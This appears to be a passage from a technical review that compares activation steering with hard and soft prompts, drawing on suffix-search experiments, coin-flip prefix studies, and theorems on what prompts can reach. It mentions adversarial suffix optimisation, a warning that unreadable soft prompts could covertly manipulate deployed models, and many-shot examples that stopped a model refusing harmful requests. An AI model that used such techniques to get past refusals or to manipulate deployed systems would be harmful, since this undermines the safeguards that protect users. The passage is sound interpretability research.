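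The template tokens are a convenient place to compare the two runs because they are the same for every question, whereas the answer's tokens differ from run to run. They come just before the answer and after the suffix, so they can attend to the suffix.

The main tests used 30 English questions, and the search found a separate suffix for each one. An automatic language detector identified German answers, and a further check excluded repetitive text. Akar also replaced the 20 tokens with 20 free vectors and fitted them by gradient descent on the same loss. This soft suffix is a soft prompt placed after the question and trained with a different loss from the usual one. The table shows the percentage of German answers, where α is the strength of the steering vector being imitated.

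| Source of the German answers | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector itself, α = 2 | 90.0 | not reported |
| Hard suffix, α = 1 | 53.3 | 80.0 |
| Hard suffix, α = 2 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Soft suffix, α = 1 | 96.7 | 93.3 |
| Soft suffix, α = 2 | 93.3 | 70.0 |

Hard suffixes at α = 2 also produced German on 96.7 per cent of the questions with Qwen3-4B and on all of them with Llama-3.2-3B.

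The scores are imprecise because they come from 30 questions and, in most runs, a single random seed. Each answer changes the score by 3.3 points, and 26 correct out of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 70 to 95 per cent. On Gemma-2-2B, switching to more precise arithmetic raised the score for hard suffixes at α = 1 from 53.3 to 70.0, a gap that Akar puts within the variation between seeds. The steering vector's 90.0 and the hard suffix's 86.7 differ by one question, which is too little to show that either is better.

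On Gemma-2-2B at α = 1, the soft suffix produced 29 German answers out of 30 and the hard suffix produced 16, a gap large enough to take more seriously. Both suffixes had the same target, so the restriction to real tokens probably held the hard suffix back, though the search procedure also differed. The hard suffix nearly caught up at α = 2, perhaps because even a partial match to a stronger target contains enough German to make the model answer in German.

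The freedom of a soft suffix can also hurt performance. On Qwen3-1.7B, the soft suffix's score fell from 93.3 to 70.0 when α rose from 1 to 2, because the model often returned an empty answer. Akar suggests that the vector was too strong and pushed the activations to extreme values. The hard suffix imitated the same target on that model and scored 96.7, perhaps because it never got close enough to the target to reach those values.

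Akar also tried a second behaviour, and the match between suffix and steering vector was weaker there.

### What the choice of target adds

Greedy coordinate gradient search was originally used to find suffixes that make the answer begin with a fixed phrase, rather than suffixes that match states. Akar used the phrase "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" (here is my answer in German). The resulting suffixes gave German answers to 36.7 per cent of the questions on Gemma-2-2B and 83.3 per cent on Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 86.7 and 96.7 per cent for the suffixes that match states. Akar tried only one phrase, so a better one might narrow the gap.

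An earlier method for matching a steering direction did less well too. It targets only a certain cosine similarity between the states and the direction, and ignores the rest of the state. On Gemma-2-2B, it reached 40.0 per cent when it used the last prompt token, as in its original form, and 53.3 per cent when it used all the template tokens. Specifying the full state at several positions seems to guide the search better.

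Putting the optimised tokens before the question was less effective. At α = 2, a hard prefix on Gemma-2-2B produced German answers to 60.0 per cent of the questions. A prefix can also change the states of the question's own tokens, so Akar tried including those states in the target, but the share of German answers fell to 33.3 per cent. The 20 tokens then had to match many more states, and the extra ones may have mattered little for the language of the answer.

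A lower loss didn't always mean more German. This became clear when Akar trained a single suffix for many questions at once.

### Moving a suffix to new questions and other models

A suffix fitted to one question could exploit details of that question, whereas a steering vector is normally the same for every question. To make the comparison fair, Akar fitted one suffix to 20 questions together, then tested it on 30 new questions and on other models.

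| Model used for fitting | 20 training questions | 30 new questions | Small related model | Larger related model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.0 | 73.3 | 65.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 95.0 | 80.0 | 95.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.0 | 96.7 | 95.0 | not tested |

The results for new questions show that one suffix can do the general job of a steering vector, with some loss on Gemma and Qwen. Text is easier than a vector to test on other models, since a vector made for one model often has the wrong number of entries for another. In the transfer tests, the other models answered the 20 training questions. The suffix from Gemma-2-2B worked on only one of the 20 on Gemma-2-9B, so it can't have been an ordinary instruction. Although it was made of real tokens, it depended on the weights it was fitted against.

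Akar then added a rewriting step halfway through the search, in which a larger language model turned the unreadable suffix into fluent text of the same length before the search continued. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, the suffix from Gemma-2-2B produced German answers to 96.7 per cent of the new questions and to all of them on Gemma-2-9B. The final loss was about the same as without rewriting, so closeness to the steered states doesn't explain the improvement.

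The rewriter may have recognised the request for German and written it out, and a readable request would also transfer to a larger model. If so, the rewritten suffix works because it is a good hard prompt, which is poor evidence that steering and prompting are equivalent. A useful comparison would be the plain sentence "Please answer in German" with no optimisation. Akar used this sentence as a starting point for the search, and on Gemma-2-2B it led to the same 86.7 per cent as starting from a row of x's.

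### Back from the suffix to a vector

Akar then turned the suffixes back into steering vectors. For each of the 30 questions on Gemma-2-2B, Akar subtracted the states at the template tokens without the suffix from the states with it. This is the same kind of difference as the Δ in *Steer Like the LLM*, here measured at the template tokens and caused by an optimised suffix. Akar removed the suffix, added the recovered vector at the same layers and tokens, and counted the German answers again.

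| Recovered vector | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A separate vector for each question | 50.0 | 63.3 |
| The average over all 30 questions | 66.7 | 80.0 |

The average worked better than the vector made for each question. Each suffix contains tokens that have nothing to do with German, and averaging probably cancels their effects, as it does in a difference in means. Akar tested the average on the same 30 questions used to compute it, so its score on new questions could be lower.

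The suffixes produced German answers to 86.7 per cent of the questions, but adding back the changes they had caused at the template tokens, at their original size, did so for only 50.0 per cent. The suffix's 20 extra positions may explain the gap. While the suffix is present, every token of the answer can attend to it directly as well as to the altered template tokens, but the recovered vector contains only the changes at the template tokens. The loss function doesn't measure the effect of attending directly to the suffix, which may also explain how the soft suffix could score slightly above the steering vector it was imitating.

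Inserting the vectors at four layers makes this harder to interpret. A change at layer 10 stays in the residual stream, so the difference measured at layer 14 already includes some of it, and adding both vectors counts that part twice. Blocking the answer tokens from attending to the suffix, while still letting the template tokens attend to it, would measure the direct effect more cleanly.

### Equal behaviour without equal states

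Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered state almost never exactly matches a state that a text prompt could produce. Because text is discrete, there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the states they produce at a layer are isolated points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Adding a vector moves a state off its point, and the new state is extremely unlikely to match another prompt's state exactly.

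The proof uses the squared distance between the steered state for one text and the natural state for another, as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero, so finding one setting of the weights where the two states differ shows that they differ with probability one. The proof gives such a setting for random vectors and for difference-in-means vectors, and an earlier result extends the argument from randomly initialised models to trained ones.

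An experimenter could still choose a vector so that the steered state at one token equals the state produced by a different prompt. Mishra and colleagues show that the states then almost surely differ at the next token. This doesn't conflict with the definition of Δ, which recovers the prompted states exactly, because the theorem concerns one fixed vector and Δ is a different vector at every token.

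The theorem concerns only exact equality. A text prompt could still come so close to a steered state that the model's output is the same, and the paper leaves the question of closeness to future work. The theorem is therefore consistent with a hard suffix that reproduces the German answers, because the suffix brings the states near enough to the target for the model to choose German words without making them equal to it. The proof also doesn't cover quantised models, which store their weights at low precision.

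Akar's tests also measured only one behaviour, the language of the answer. Nobody compared the steered model with the model given the suffix on the quality of their answers or the mistakes they made. Two interventions can also behave alike on ordinary questions but differ when the user pushes back, as written prompts and steering vectors did in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*. Adding "please reply in English" to the 30 questions would test whether the suffix and the vector it imitates hold up equally well against a contrary request.

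## What soft prompts can reach that text cannot, and whether the model reads them as language

Akar's soft suffixes beat hard ones at the lower steering strength, but a longer search might have found better hard suffixes. Genewein and colleagues avoided this problem by working with coin flips. Their vocabulary has only two tokens, so they could try all 64 hard prefixes of six tokens. They could also calculate the best possible prediction and measure how far each kind of prefix fell short of it.

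### A prompt as evidence about the task

They trained two small networks on sequences of 100 flips. One was a transformer and the other an LSTM, an older design that processes one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Each sequence came from a new coin, with a probability of heads chosen at random between 0 and 1. To predict such a sequence well, a network has to estimate the coin from the flips so far. By Bayes' rule, after k heads in n flips, the probability that the next flip is heads is

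(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Training pushes a network towards this formula, because no other predictor has a lower average loss on these sequences.

A prompt made of flips then acts as evidence. If an experimenter puts extra flips in front of a sequence, the network counts them as if they came from the same coin. Suppose the aim is to adapt the network to one coin that lands heads with probability 0.2. A predictor that knows the coin says 0.2 every time. The formula gives:

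| Prefix | Prediction before the first flip | Prediction after 3 heads in 5 flips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 6 flips, 1 of them heads | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 100 flips, 20 of them heads | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Six coin flips are weak evidence, so a short lucky streak can still change the prediction a lot. Genewein and colleagues show that a long enough hard prefix can bring an ideal predictor arbitrarily close to the optimum if the target is a single task that its pretraining covered.

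In the experiment, a soft prompt of six vectors reached the best possible performance on both networks, but the best hard prefix of six tokens and the prefixes that mix the two tokens did not. The researchers fitted the soft prompt on sequences of 50 flips, and it performed only slightly worse on sequences of up to 200.

They also plotted the two main directions along which the networks' internal states vary. One tracked the number of flips so far and the other the ratio of heads to tails. In the transformer, the soft prompt moved the states outside the region that real flips produce, but later flips still changed them in an orderly way. Six fitted vectors seem to be able to put the network in a state that corresponds to far more evidence than six flips. For this target, a hard prompt could supply the same evidence, but it would need more tokens.

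### A target that no prefix reached

The second target was a mixture. Each sequence came from one of two coins, with a probability of heads of 0.2 or 0.8, and both were equally likely. After ten flips, the best predictor is usually almost certain which coin it has. The pretrained predictor is not, whatever flips come first:

| Predictor | After 7 heads in 10 flips | After 3 heads in 10 flips |
|---|---|---|
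| Best for the mixture | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Pretrained, no prefix | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Pretrained, prefix of 3 heads and 3 tails | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Pretrained, prefix of 6 heads | 0.78 | 0.56 |

A balanced prefix makes things worse because it is evidence for a fair coin, and neither coin is fair. A prefix of heads helps with one coin and hurts with the other. No choice of flips avoids this. The predictor starts by treating every probability of heads p as equally likely. Each head multiplies the weight on p by p, and each tail multiplies it by 1 − p. After k heads in n flips, the weight is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which has a single peak at k/n, but the mixture needs two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8.

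This argument covers only hard prefixes, because the vectors of a soft prompt aren't flips. A soft prompt could in principle have reprogrammed the network. It improved the predictions for the mixture but stayed short of the optimum on both networks, even when extended from 6 vectors to 25. Retraining all the weights reached the optimum, and so did LoRA on the transformer. These experiments used small networks, so they don't prove that no soft prompt would work.

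The limit comes from what the network learned in pretraining. If the predictor's prior had allowed only coins that land heads with probability 1/3 or 2/3, a balanced prefix would have left both possibilities open. Genewein and colleagues also consider an idealised predictor that gives some weight to every computable process. A hard prompt can make it approximate any computable distribution, but the prompt may have to be very long, and whether a short one would do is an open problem. Nobody can write down a large language model's prior, so it is hard to say which tasks are out of its reach. Genewein and colleagues see their account as consistent with Petrov and colleagues' finding that prefixes bring out skills a model already has.

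### Soft prompts for an untrained network

A soft prompt made even an untrained transformer predict the two-coin mixture fairly well, and it came close to the optimum for coins of random bias. The Bayesian account can't explain this, because the network's weights were random and it had no learned prior for evidence to update. The other kinds of prefix were ineffective. The soft prompt had 768 fitted numbers (6 × 128).

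This may be possible partly because an attention layer averages over earlier positions. Even with random weights, its output depends on the share of heads so far, and a soft prompt can adjust how that output turns into a prediction. The untrained LSTM has no attention layer, and soft prompts had very little effect on it.

The untrained transformer's predictions got worse quickly after 50 flips, the length used for fitting. With the pretrained networks, the soft prompt for the single coin kept working well beyond that length. This suggests that the soft prompt relied on a general counting method the pretrained networks had already learned, whereas in the untrained transformer it produced a solution that worked only for the lengths it was fitted on.

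The two-token vocabulary exaggerates the advantage of soft prompts, but Genewein and colleagues still expect these prompts to beat searches over text in large language models, if there is enough data to fit them.

### What a prompt can do in a built model and in a given one

Theorists have proved both that prompts can do almost anything and that they can't do some very simple things. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, prove a result of each kind. The positive one says that there is a transformer which a suitable prompt can turn into a close approximation of any function in a wide class, with the weights fixed. The class consists of functions from sequences to sequences whose output changes at a limited rate as the input changes. The proof builds the transformer:

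1. Round inputs and outputs to a grid, so that only finitely many functions remain. If the input and the output are each a single number, rounded to 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9, there are 10¹⁰ functions.
2. Number the functions and let the prompt spell out the number of the one that is wanted. Ten positions with ten possible values each are enough.
3. Choose the weights so that the transformer looks up the output for that function and that input.

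The weights of this transformer already contain every function, and the prompt only selects one. The prompt vectors also come from a finite grid, so hard tokens with suitable embeddings could do the same. The theorem therefore doesn't show any advantage of soft prompts over text.

The negative result applies to a transformer with fixed weights. For a single layer that meets some mild conditions, Wang and colleagues construct datasets that no soft prompt of any length can fit exactly. The formula for one attention head shows how this can happen. With a soft prompt, the head's output is (1 − λ) × old + λ × u, where u is the weighted mean of the soft tokens' values. If two questions have the same length and end in the same token, that token has the same query in the first layer for both, so u is also the same. Suppose the head's old outputs at that token are (0, 0) for the first question and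 (0, 1) for the second.

A task that requires the outputs (0, −1) and (0, 2) pushes the two outputs apart. Lowering the first output requires the second number in u to be negative, but raising the other requires it to be greater than 1. Adding soft tokens changes u and λ, but no u can meet both conditions.

Another task might require (1, 0) and (1, 1), which shifts both outputs by the same amount. No u produces these outputs exactly, but u = (100, 0.5) with λ = 0.01 gives (1, 0.005) and (1, 0.995). Adding the constant vector (1, 0) to the head's output produces them exactly. So in one layer, a steering vector can apply a uniform shift that a soft prompt can only approximate, using a very large value and a tiny share of attention. But no constant vector can push the two outputs apart.

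Wang and colleagues extend the negative results to deeper models with further conditions. Under these, a prompt can at best fit functions that never give two inputs the same output. Lester and colleagues got good results on classification, even though classification gives many inputs the same label. Real models may not meet the conditions, and a classifier needs only to give the right label the highest score, which is easier than producing an exact output vector.

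They also compare parameter counts. To memorise n examples with a single layer, prompt tuning needs at least some multiple of n parameters, while some multiple of n is enough for LoRA. Both bounds grow in proportion to n, so they don't establish that LoRA needs fewer parameters.

### Hard prompts that are too short or too long

The limits on soft prompts also apply to hard (text) prompts, because every hard prompt is a possible soft prompt. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves further limits that depend on prompts being made of tokens.

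There are too few short text prompts to reliably produce every long answer. Gemma-2-2B has about 2³⁶⁰ possible 20-token prompts and about 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible 100-token answers. For a given question, each prompt can make at most one answer more likely than not, so nearly all 100-token answers have no 20-token prompt that reliably produces them. Most of those answers are gibberish, so the argument matters more for reciting arbitrary strings than for ordinary tasks. It doesn't apply to soft prompts, which don't come from a finite list.

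A text prompt also has little effect on the average loss per token when the answer is much longer than the prompt. A finite vocabulary limits how much attention any one token can attract, so a short prompt's share of attention must shrink as the answer grows. In the simplified transformer that Yu and colleagues analyse, a soft vector could have any norm and so attract as much attention as needed. Real models normalise each state before computing keys, which limits this freedom.

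Prompts that are far longer than the question and answer cause the opposite problem. The model gives nearly the same probabilities for any two questions with the same length and last token, because the prompt outweighs the question's other tokens. Yu and colleagues combine the two problems to show more generally that, for some sets of questions, no transformer can give every possible set of answers through hard prompts of reasonable length. Long answers need long prompts, which hide the differences between the questions. If the answers have a maximum length, a transformer designed for those questions can avoid the problem.

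These statements describe what happens as lengths grow, but not the length at which the trouble starts. Chat models often run with system prompts thousands of tokens long and still distinguish between questions, so the threshold may be far above the lengths in everyday use.

Yu and colleagues also prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a hard prompt of limited length can reach a given loss, even for a single question and answer. A proposed prompt can be checked quickly, but no known method finds a good one quickly in every case. The proof encodes logic puzzles in a specially built transformer, so it describes the worst case, and searches such as greedy coordinate gradient can still succeed in practice. Still, the result is a reason for caution when a soft prompt beats the best text that someone found, because better text may exist. The proof also doesn't show that fitting a soft prompt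 is easy. Gradient descent can adjust a soft prompt smoothly, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

The paper's last result is that the number of examples needed to ensure a fitted prompt works about as well on new examples grows in proportion to the prompt's length. For a 20-token prompt and Gemma's vocabulary, the bound requires about 210,000 examples to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that the success rate on new examples is within 10 percentage points of the rate on the old ones. Akar's suffixes mostly worked on new questions after being fitted to only 20, but the guarantee covers every possible prompt and task, so it requires far more examples than a simple request for German.

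### Whether any text produces a steered state

Mishra and colleagues proved that a steered state almost never equals a state that text produces. Their proof builds on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which showed that different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states. Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state. They also developed SipIt, an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the states.

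SipIt tries tokens from the vocabulary one by one in the first position until the resulting state matches the recorded one, then keeps that token and moves on to the second position. For ten tokens and a vocabulary of 256,000, this takes at most 2.56 million attempts, whereas trying whole prompts would take about 10⁵⁴.

Mishra and colleagues applied the SipIt algorithm to three small chat models, with ten prompts for each of two steering vectors. It recovered the original prompts from the unsteered states. With steered states, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, because no token produced a state close to the required one. When forced to choose the nearest token at each position, it usually returned the original question word for word, and the model answered as it would without steering. Even strong steering didn't bring the states closer to those of other words. A steered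 state therefore resembles the original question's state plus something that no word at that position supplies.

This test allows only prompts of the same length as the original, so it excludes the most obvious candidate, the question followed by an instruction. Mishra and colleagues also tried other methods, including prefix-tuning and an automatic prompt optimiser, and none of them reproduced the steered states. Akar added 20 tokens and got much closer to the behaviour of a steering vector, but that vector steered only the template tokens before the answer. Mishra and colleagues steered every token, including those of the question, so a prompt has to match many more states.

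Their theorem doesn't cover soft prompts, because the proof depends on there being finitely many texts. At layer 0, a soft prompt can match any steered embedding at its own positions by definition. At a later layer, each position's state has d numbers and so does its adjustable embedding, so a small steering vector may well correspond to some small change in that token's embedding. But that change would generally differ for each token of each question, whereas a soft prompt is a fixed set of vectors. Experiments would have to show whether a fixed soft prompt could bring the states of every question close to their steered versions, and the failed attempt with prefix-tuning is a first indication that this is difficult.

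### Why the nearest words mislead

The simplest way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the vocabulary token whose embedding is nearest. Akar tried this with the soft suffixes that had produced German answers, and the resulting token strings produced none. The discrete search did find hard suffixes that produce German, but replacing vectors with their nearest tokens did not.

Khashabi and colleagues (2022) found that the tokens nearest to soft prompts trained for language tasks often had nothing to do with the task. *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature* (Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, 2023) reported that soft prompts lie in regions of the embedding space separate from those that natural language occupies, so comparing them directly with words may mislead. It also warned of a security risk, since someone could use an unreadable soft prompt to manipulate a deployed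 model without being noticed.

The most detailed evidence comes from models that work with images. Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, fitted 4,800 embeddings for 40 visual concepts. They used one model that generates images from text, one that finds objects, and one that classifies images. Each model processes its prompt with a text encoder, and each fitted embedding acts as a new word for a concept shown in eight pictures.

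For each concept, the experiment started from ten different words and limited how far the vector could move from its starting point. Performance stopped improving at a distance where the starting word was still the vector's nearest word in the vocabulary. One vector whose nearest word was "cat" made the image generator draw a vase. Two vectors for a toy duck, one near "vase" and the other near "candle", produced almost the same picture. Starting from an unrelated word worked about as well as starting from a related one.

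In the terms of the placeholder identity, the starting word is the placeholder and the small displacement δ produces the effect. The word nearest the fitted vector then shows only where the fitting began. Distance in the embedding space counts every direction equally, but a model can be far more sensitive to some directions than to others, so a vector can stay close to "cat" and have a completely different effect. Trabucco and colleagues compare these displacements to adversarial attacks, small changes to an input that cause a model to make mistakes. The displacements acted mainly in the last layers of the text encoder, and they usually failed when the researchers transferred them to another model.

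Bailey and colleagues found soft prompts away from natural language. Trabucco and colleagues found working ones right next to ordinary words, but they had forced the vectors to stay close to words, so the two findings are compatible. Working soft prompts seem to exist in many parts of the embedding space, and where a fitted vector ends up depends on how the fitting started and how it was constrained.

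Fitting a prompt against the weights can make it unreadable even when it consists of real tokens. Akar's hard suffixes, for example, were mostly unreadable. Genewein and colleagues point to a study by Wenliang and colleagues (2025) of the best hard prefixes for simple binary sequences. The best prefix depended heavily on the pretraining data and on details such as sequence length, so reading a prefix may not reveal its purpose.

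### A soft prompt inside a sentence

Nearest-word decoding ignores what the model does with a soft prompt after the embedding layer. *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026) examines those later states and also asks the model to describe the soft prompt. The project trained a soft prompt to make a model answer in Spanish, then asked the model what it had been told. With an ordinary soft prompt, the model couldn't report the instruction.

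The project then examined the model's internal states with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe a state as a combination of a few "features" from a large collection. Researchers label the features according to the text that activates them. The word "dream", for example, activates features for sleep and for verbs. A soft prompt for Spanish activated few or no Spanish features, even though the model answered in Spanish.

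The results changed when the project trained the soft prompt inside the frame "Please §.", where § stands for the fitted vector. The soft prompt now activated features for Spanish, and when asked what it had been told, the model replied "Please respond in Spanish." The method also worked for short answers and for deliberately wrong ones. The proposed explanation is that the surrounding words keep the later states close to those of ordinary language. This seems plausible, because the vector has to work where a verb or a short instruction would normally appear. But training could still produce an unusual vector, since the loss still depends only on the behaviour.

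The project page reports few numbers, so it is hard to tell how often the model described its soft prompt correctly. The correct descriptions may also have a simpler explanation. A vector that pushes the model towards Spanish may make the word "Spanish" more likely in any reply, including one about its instructions. The ordinary soft prompt is some evidence against this, because it also produced Spanish answers but the model failed to describe it. However, the two vectors may have differed in strength. Asking the model an unrelated question, such as what someone had written on a sign, would test this explanation. If the model mentioned Spanish there too, its description of the soft prompt would be much weaker evidence that it had read the prompt.

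The project also steered the model along the "assistant axis", an activation direction that Lu and colleagues described in 2026. This steering pushes the model towards dramatic, literary role-play. The project then trained a soft prompt to reproduce the behaviour and asked the model to describe it. The descriptions included "Emulate J.G. Ballard", "respond in the style of William S. Burroughs" and invented characters such as "the voice of Iaeb Jagthos". No single description captured the whole behaviour.

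This is another way to get from a steering vector to text. Akar searched for tokens that match the steered states, while this method fits a soft prompt to the steered behaviour and has the model put that prompt into words. The words are easier to judge than an unreadable suffix because one can use them as a prompt. If "Emulate J.G. Ballard" made the unsteered model write as the steered one did, the description would be accurate for the purposes of control. Comparing how well soft prompts trained with and without the frame reproduce the behaviour would also show whether making a soft prompt readable reduces the reach it had in the coin-flip networks.

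## Possible dividing lines between prompting and steering

A soft prompt that the model can describe in words seems to belong with written instructions, but its values come from gradient descent, like those of a trained steering vector. Whether we call it a prompt or an activation intervention depends on which difference between prompting and steering we treat as decisive. There are at least six possible dividing lines. Nearly all of them separate a typed instruction from a vector added at every token, but they divide the methods in between differently.

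### The insertion layer

The simplest rule is that anything entering at layer 0 is a prompt and anything entering later is steering. Turner and colleagues sorted methods roughly this way. A vector that enters at layer 0 gets the same processing as a word, and one added later skips some of it.

But Turner and colleagues' "weddings" vector already worked at the first layer. Under the rule, the same kind of vector would be a prompt at layer 0 and steering one layer higher. The rule also separates soft prompts from prefix-tuning, although a soft prompt placed first is a restricted kind of prefix.

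### Adding positions or editing existing ones

Zhu and Zhu distinguish prompting, which adds positions, from steering, which edits existing ones. By this rule, soft prompts and prefix-tuning both count as prompting. Added positions use up space in the context window, whereas Bao notes in *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner* that knowledge stored in a steering vector would take up no input slots.

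If steering means editing existing positions and prompting means adding new ones, then changing "Answer in English" to "Answer in German" counts as steering, though nobody would call it that. The change adds no position and only replaces one embedding with another. Adding vectors to a row of spaces also edits only existing positions, but by the placeholder identity it has the same result as inserting a soft prompt. Whether it is prompting or steering depends on whether we count the spaces as part of the original input. This question matters in practice because chat templates supply placeholder tokens with every message.

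### Whether text could produce the same states

The best argument for drawing the line at text is a theorem by Mishra and colleagues that text almost never reproduces a steered state exactly. The proof doesn't cover the quantised version of Llama-3.2-1B they tested, but their search for a matching prompt failed there too. Drawing the line at text also matches what an ordinary user can do, since a chat window accepts only text.

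This dividing line puts soft prompts on the same side as steering. In a preliminary test, Mishra and colleagues fitted between 1 and 15 soft tokens to a single question. The tokens did not reproduce the steered answer, either as vectors or after conversion to the nearest real tokens.

But some direct changes to activations fall on the text side. Adding the embedding of "weddings" minus the embedding of a space at layer 0 is an activation intervention, but it has the same effect as typing the word. The rule is also stricter than most purposes require, since Akar's hard suffixes imitated a steering vector's behaviour without exactly matching the activations it produced.

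### Written by hand or fitted against the weights

One possible dividing line is whether a prompt was written as an instruction or fitted against one model's weights. A written instruction usually works on any model that understands the language, while a fitted prompt may fail on another model, as Akar's suffix for Gemma-2-2B did on Gemma-2-9B. Fitted prompts are also harder to read.

Whether a method uses gradients is a poor dividing line between prompting and steering. It groups difference-in-means vectors with typed instructions, because neither needs gradients, and it groups a suffix of real tokens found by gradient search with soft prompts.

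Fitting is also a matter of degree. Mishra and colleagues used GEPA, an automatic method that improves a text prompt over repeated rounds, to imitate steered answers. It typically produced a prompt that showed the model part of the answer and asked it to continue in the same way. These prompts were readable text, but they were closely fitted to one target. A person who tries 30 wordings and keeps the best is doing something similar.

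### Acting once or at every token

Whether an intervention acts once or at every token affects the amount of computation as well as the model's behaviour. Bao points out that steering only the prompt adds computation only while the model reads the prompt, so the overhead doesn't grow with the length of the answer.

Duration also mattered in a small test of task learning. Bao trained steering vectors for all layers of Llama-7B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was 38 per cent without training, 56 per cent with vectors at every token, 63 per cent with vectors at four prompt tokens and 68.9 per cent with LoRA. Bao concludes that such vectors probably help more with the format of the answers than with new knowledge.

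Prefix Steering and PrOSV break this rule because they edit activations but act only at the start. Even methods that steer every token can have most of their effect early. Zhu and Zhu cite a report that DAS, which adapts its strength as the text goes on, steers most strongly near the beginning. A written prompt can also act repeatedly, for example when an application adds "Please answer in German" to every user message.

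### Information or a direct change of state

One possible dividing line is that a prompt gives the model information, while steering changes its state directly. A person has to understand a request to be polite in order to follow it, but an electrode can move their arm without involving their understanding. Mishra and colleagues similarly liken steering to a brain-computer interface that moves a muscle by external stimulation.

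Self-verbalised soft prompts show why it is hard to separate prompting from steering by testing whether the model can report its instruction. A soft prompt trained inside a sentence can pass this test where an ordinary soft prompt fails.

A steering vector can also carry information in an ordinary sense. Bao mentions an earlier experiment in which a single steering intervention, which sets one direction of the state to a fixed value, stored up to 2,000 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

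In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) question the distinction more generally. They argue that examples in a prompt and steering vectors both change how strongly a model believes that a concept applies. For a psychopathic persona, for example, the "belief" is the probability p that the model answers as that persona would.

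Bayes' rule says that the log odds of a concept equal its log odds before any evidence (the prior) plus a term for the evidence. The account assigns one method to each part:

- Examples supply evidence. If every example fits the persona, an ideal reasoner's evidence would grow in proportion to their number N. Language models learn more slowly than that from additional examples, so the researchers use a power of N below one.
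- Steering changes the prior. The researchers assume that concepts correspond to nearly perpendicular directions and that the log odds depend linearly on the state. Adding m times the concept's direction then raises the log odds by a fixed multiple of m, whatever the text.

Together these give

log [p / (1 − p)] = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log odds with no examples and no steering, a is the effect of one unit of steering, γ sets the weight of the evidence, and α sets how quickly additional examples lose value. The model is as likely as not to answer as the persona when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

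N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The probability of an answer that fits the persona is then:

| Examples in the prompt | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 |
| 36 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| 64 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 |

One unit of steering cuts the number of examples needed to reach even odds from 36 to 16, and one unit in the opposite direction raises it to 64. The effects of steering and examples add in log odds but not in probability, so the same unit of steering adds less than 2 percentage points to the probability with no examples and 38 points with 16. A small change in either can therefore cause a sudden change in behaviour near the boundary.

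Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas (psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two forms of moral nihilism). Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a certain statement. The persona's answer was "no" for half of them, so a vector that merely favoured "yes" would not have helped. Each prompt contained 0 to 128 questions with the persona's answers, followed by a new question. They added a difference-in-means vector at one layer, at 33 strengths, and averaged the results over 100 random prompts for each combination.

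They then fitted a, b, γ and α and predicted the results for strengths left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 over the five personas. A high correlation is fairly easy to get when probabilities rise smoothly from 0 to 1, so the crossover point N* is a harder test. The correlation between predicted and actual crossover points was 0.97 on both this model and Gemma-2-9B, and 0.91 on Qwen-2.5-7B. The formula also predicted the probabilities well on Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona, and on a task with swapped sentiment labels.

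The formula works only for moderate steering. On Llama-3.1-8B, it held for steering strengths of about −3 to 3 for the first three personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the nihilist ones. Outside these ranges, the answers drifted towards half "yes" and half "no", even after many examples. On phi-4-mini-instruct, the vectors had no clear effect. The formula also describes averages over many prompts, and the main tests offer only two answers, so it may not carry over to open-ended text.

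Even where it fits, the account doesn't show that steering changes a prior in any deeper sense, because any influence that shifts the log odds by the same amount for every input would enter the formula in the same place. An instruction such as "You are ruthless" might have this effect, but the experiments varied only the number of examples. Soft prompts could be tested in the same way, by checking whether a fitted prompt shifts the log odds equally whatever the number of examples.

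Mishra and colleagues accept the belief account as a useful abstraction but deny that it makes prompting and steering equivalent. They gave Llama-3.2-1B up to 64 examples of answers to requests it would normally refuse, and compared its states with those of a model steered away from refusing. With 32 or 64 examples the model often stopped refusing, as the steered model did, but its states moved further from the steered ones as they added examples. The steered states were closest to the model's states with no examples.

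Both results can be right, because the belief account predicts the odds of an answer and the experiment measures the distance between internal states. That distance includes every difference a long prompt makes, such as its subject matter, so the part related to refusal could still have moved in the same direction. Measuring only the movement along the steering vector would show whether it did. Bigelow and colleagues report one sign that the direction changes with context, which is that a steering vector computed after a single example had a much lower cosine similarity with the one computed without examples.

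### The criteria side by side

The table applies the six criteria to six methods. It assumes that the steering vectors are differences in means, since a trained vector would count as fitted.

| Method | Enters at | Positions | Text can produce it | Fitted with gradients | Acts | Taken as information |
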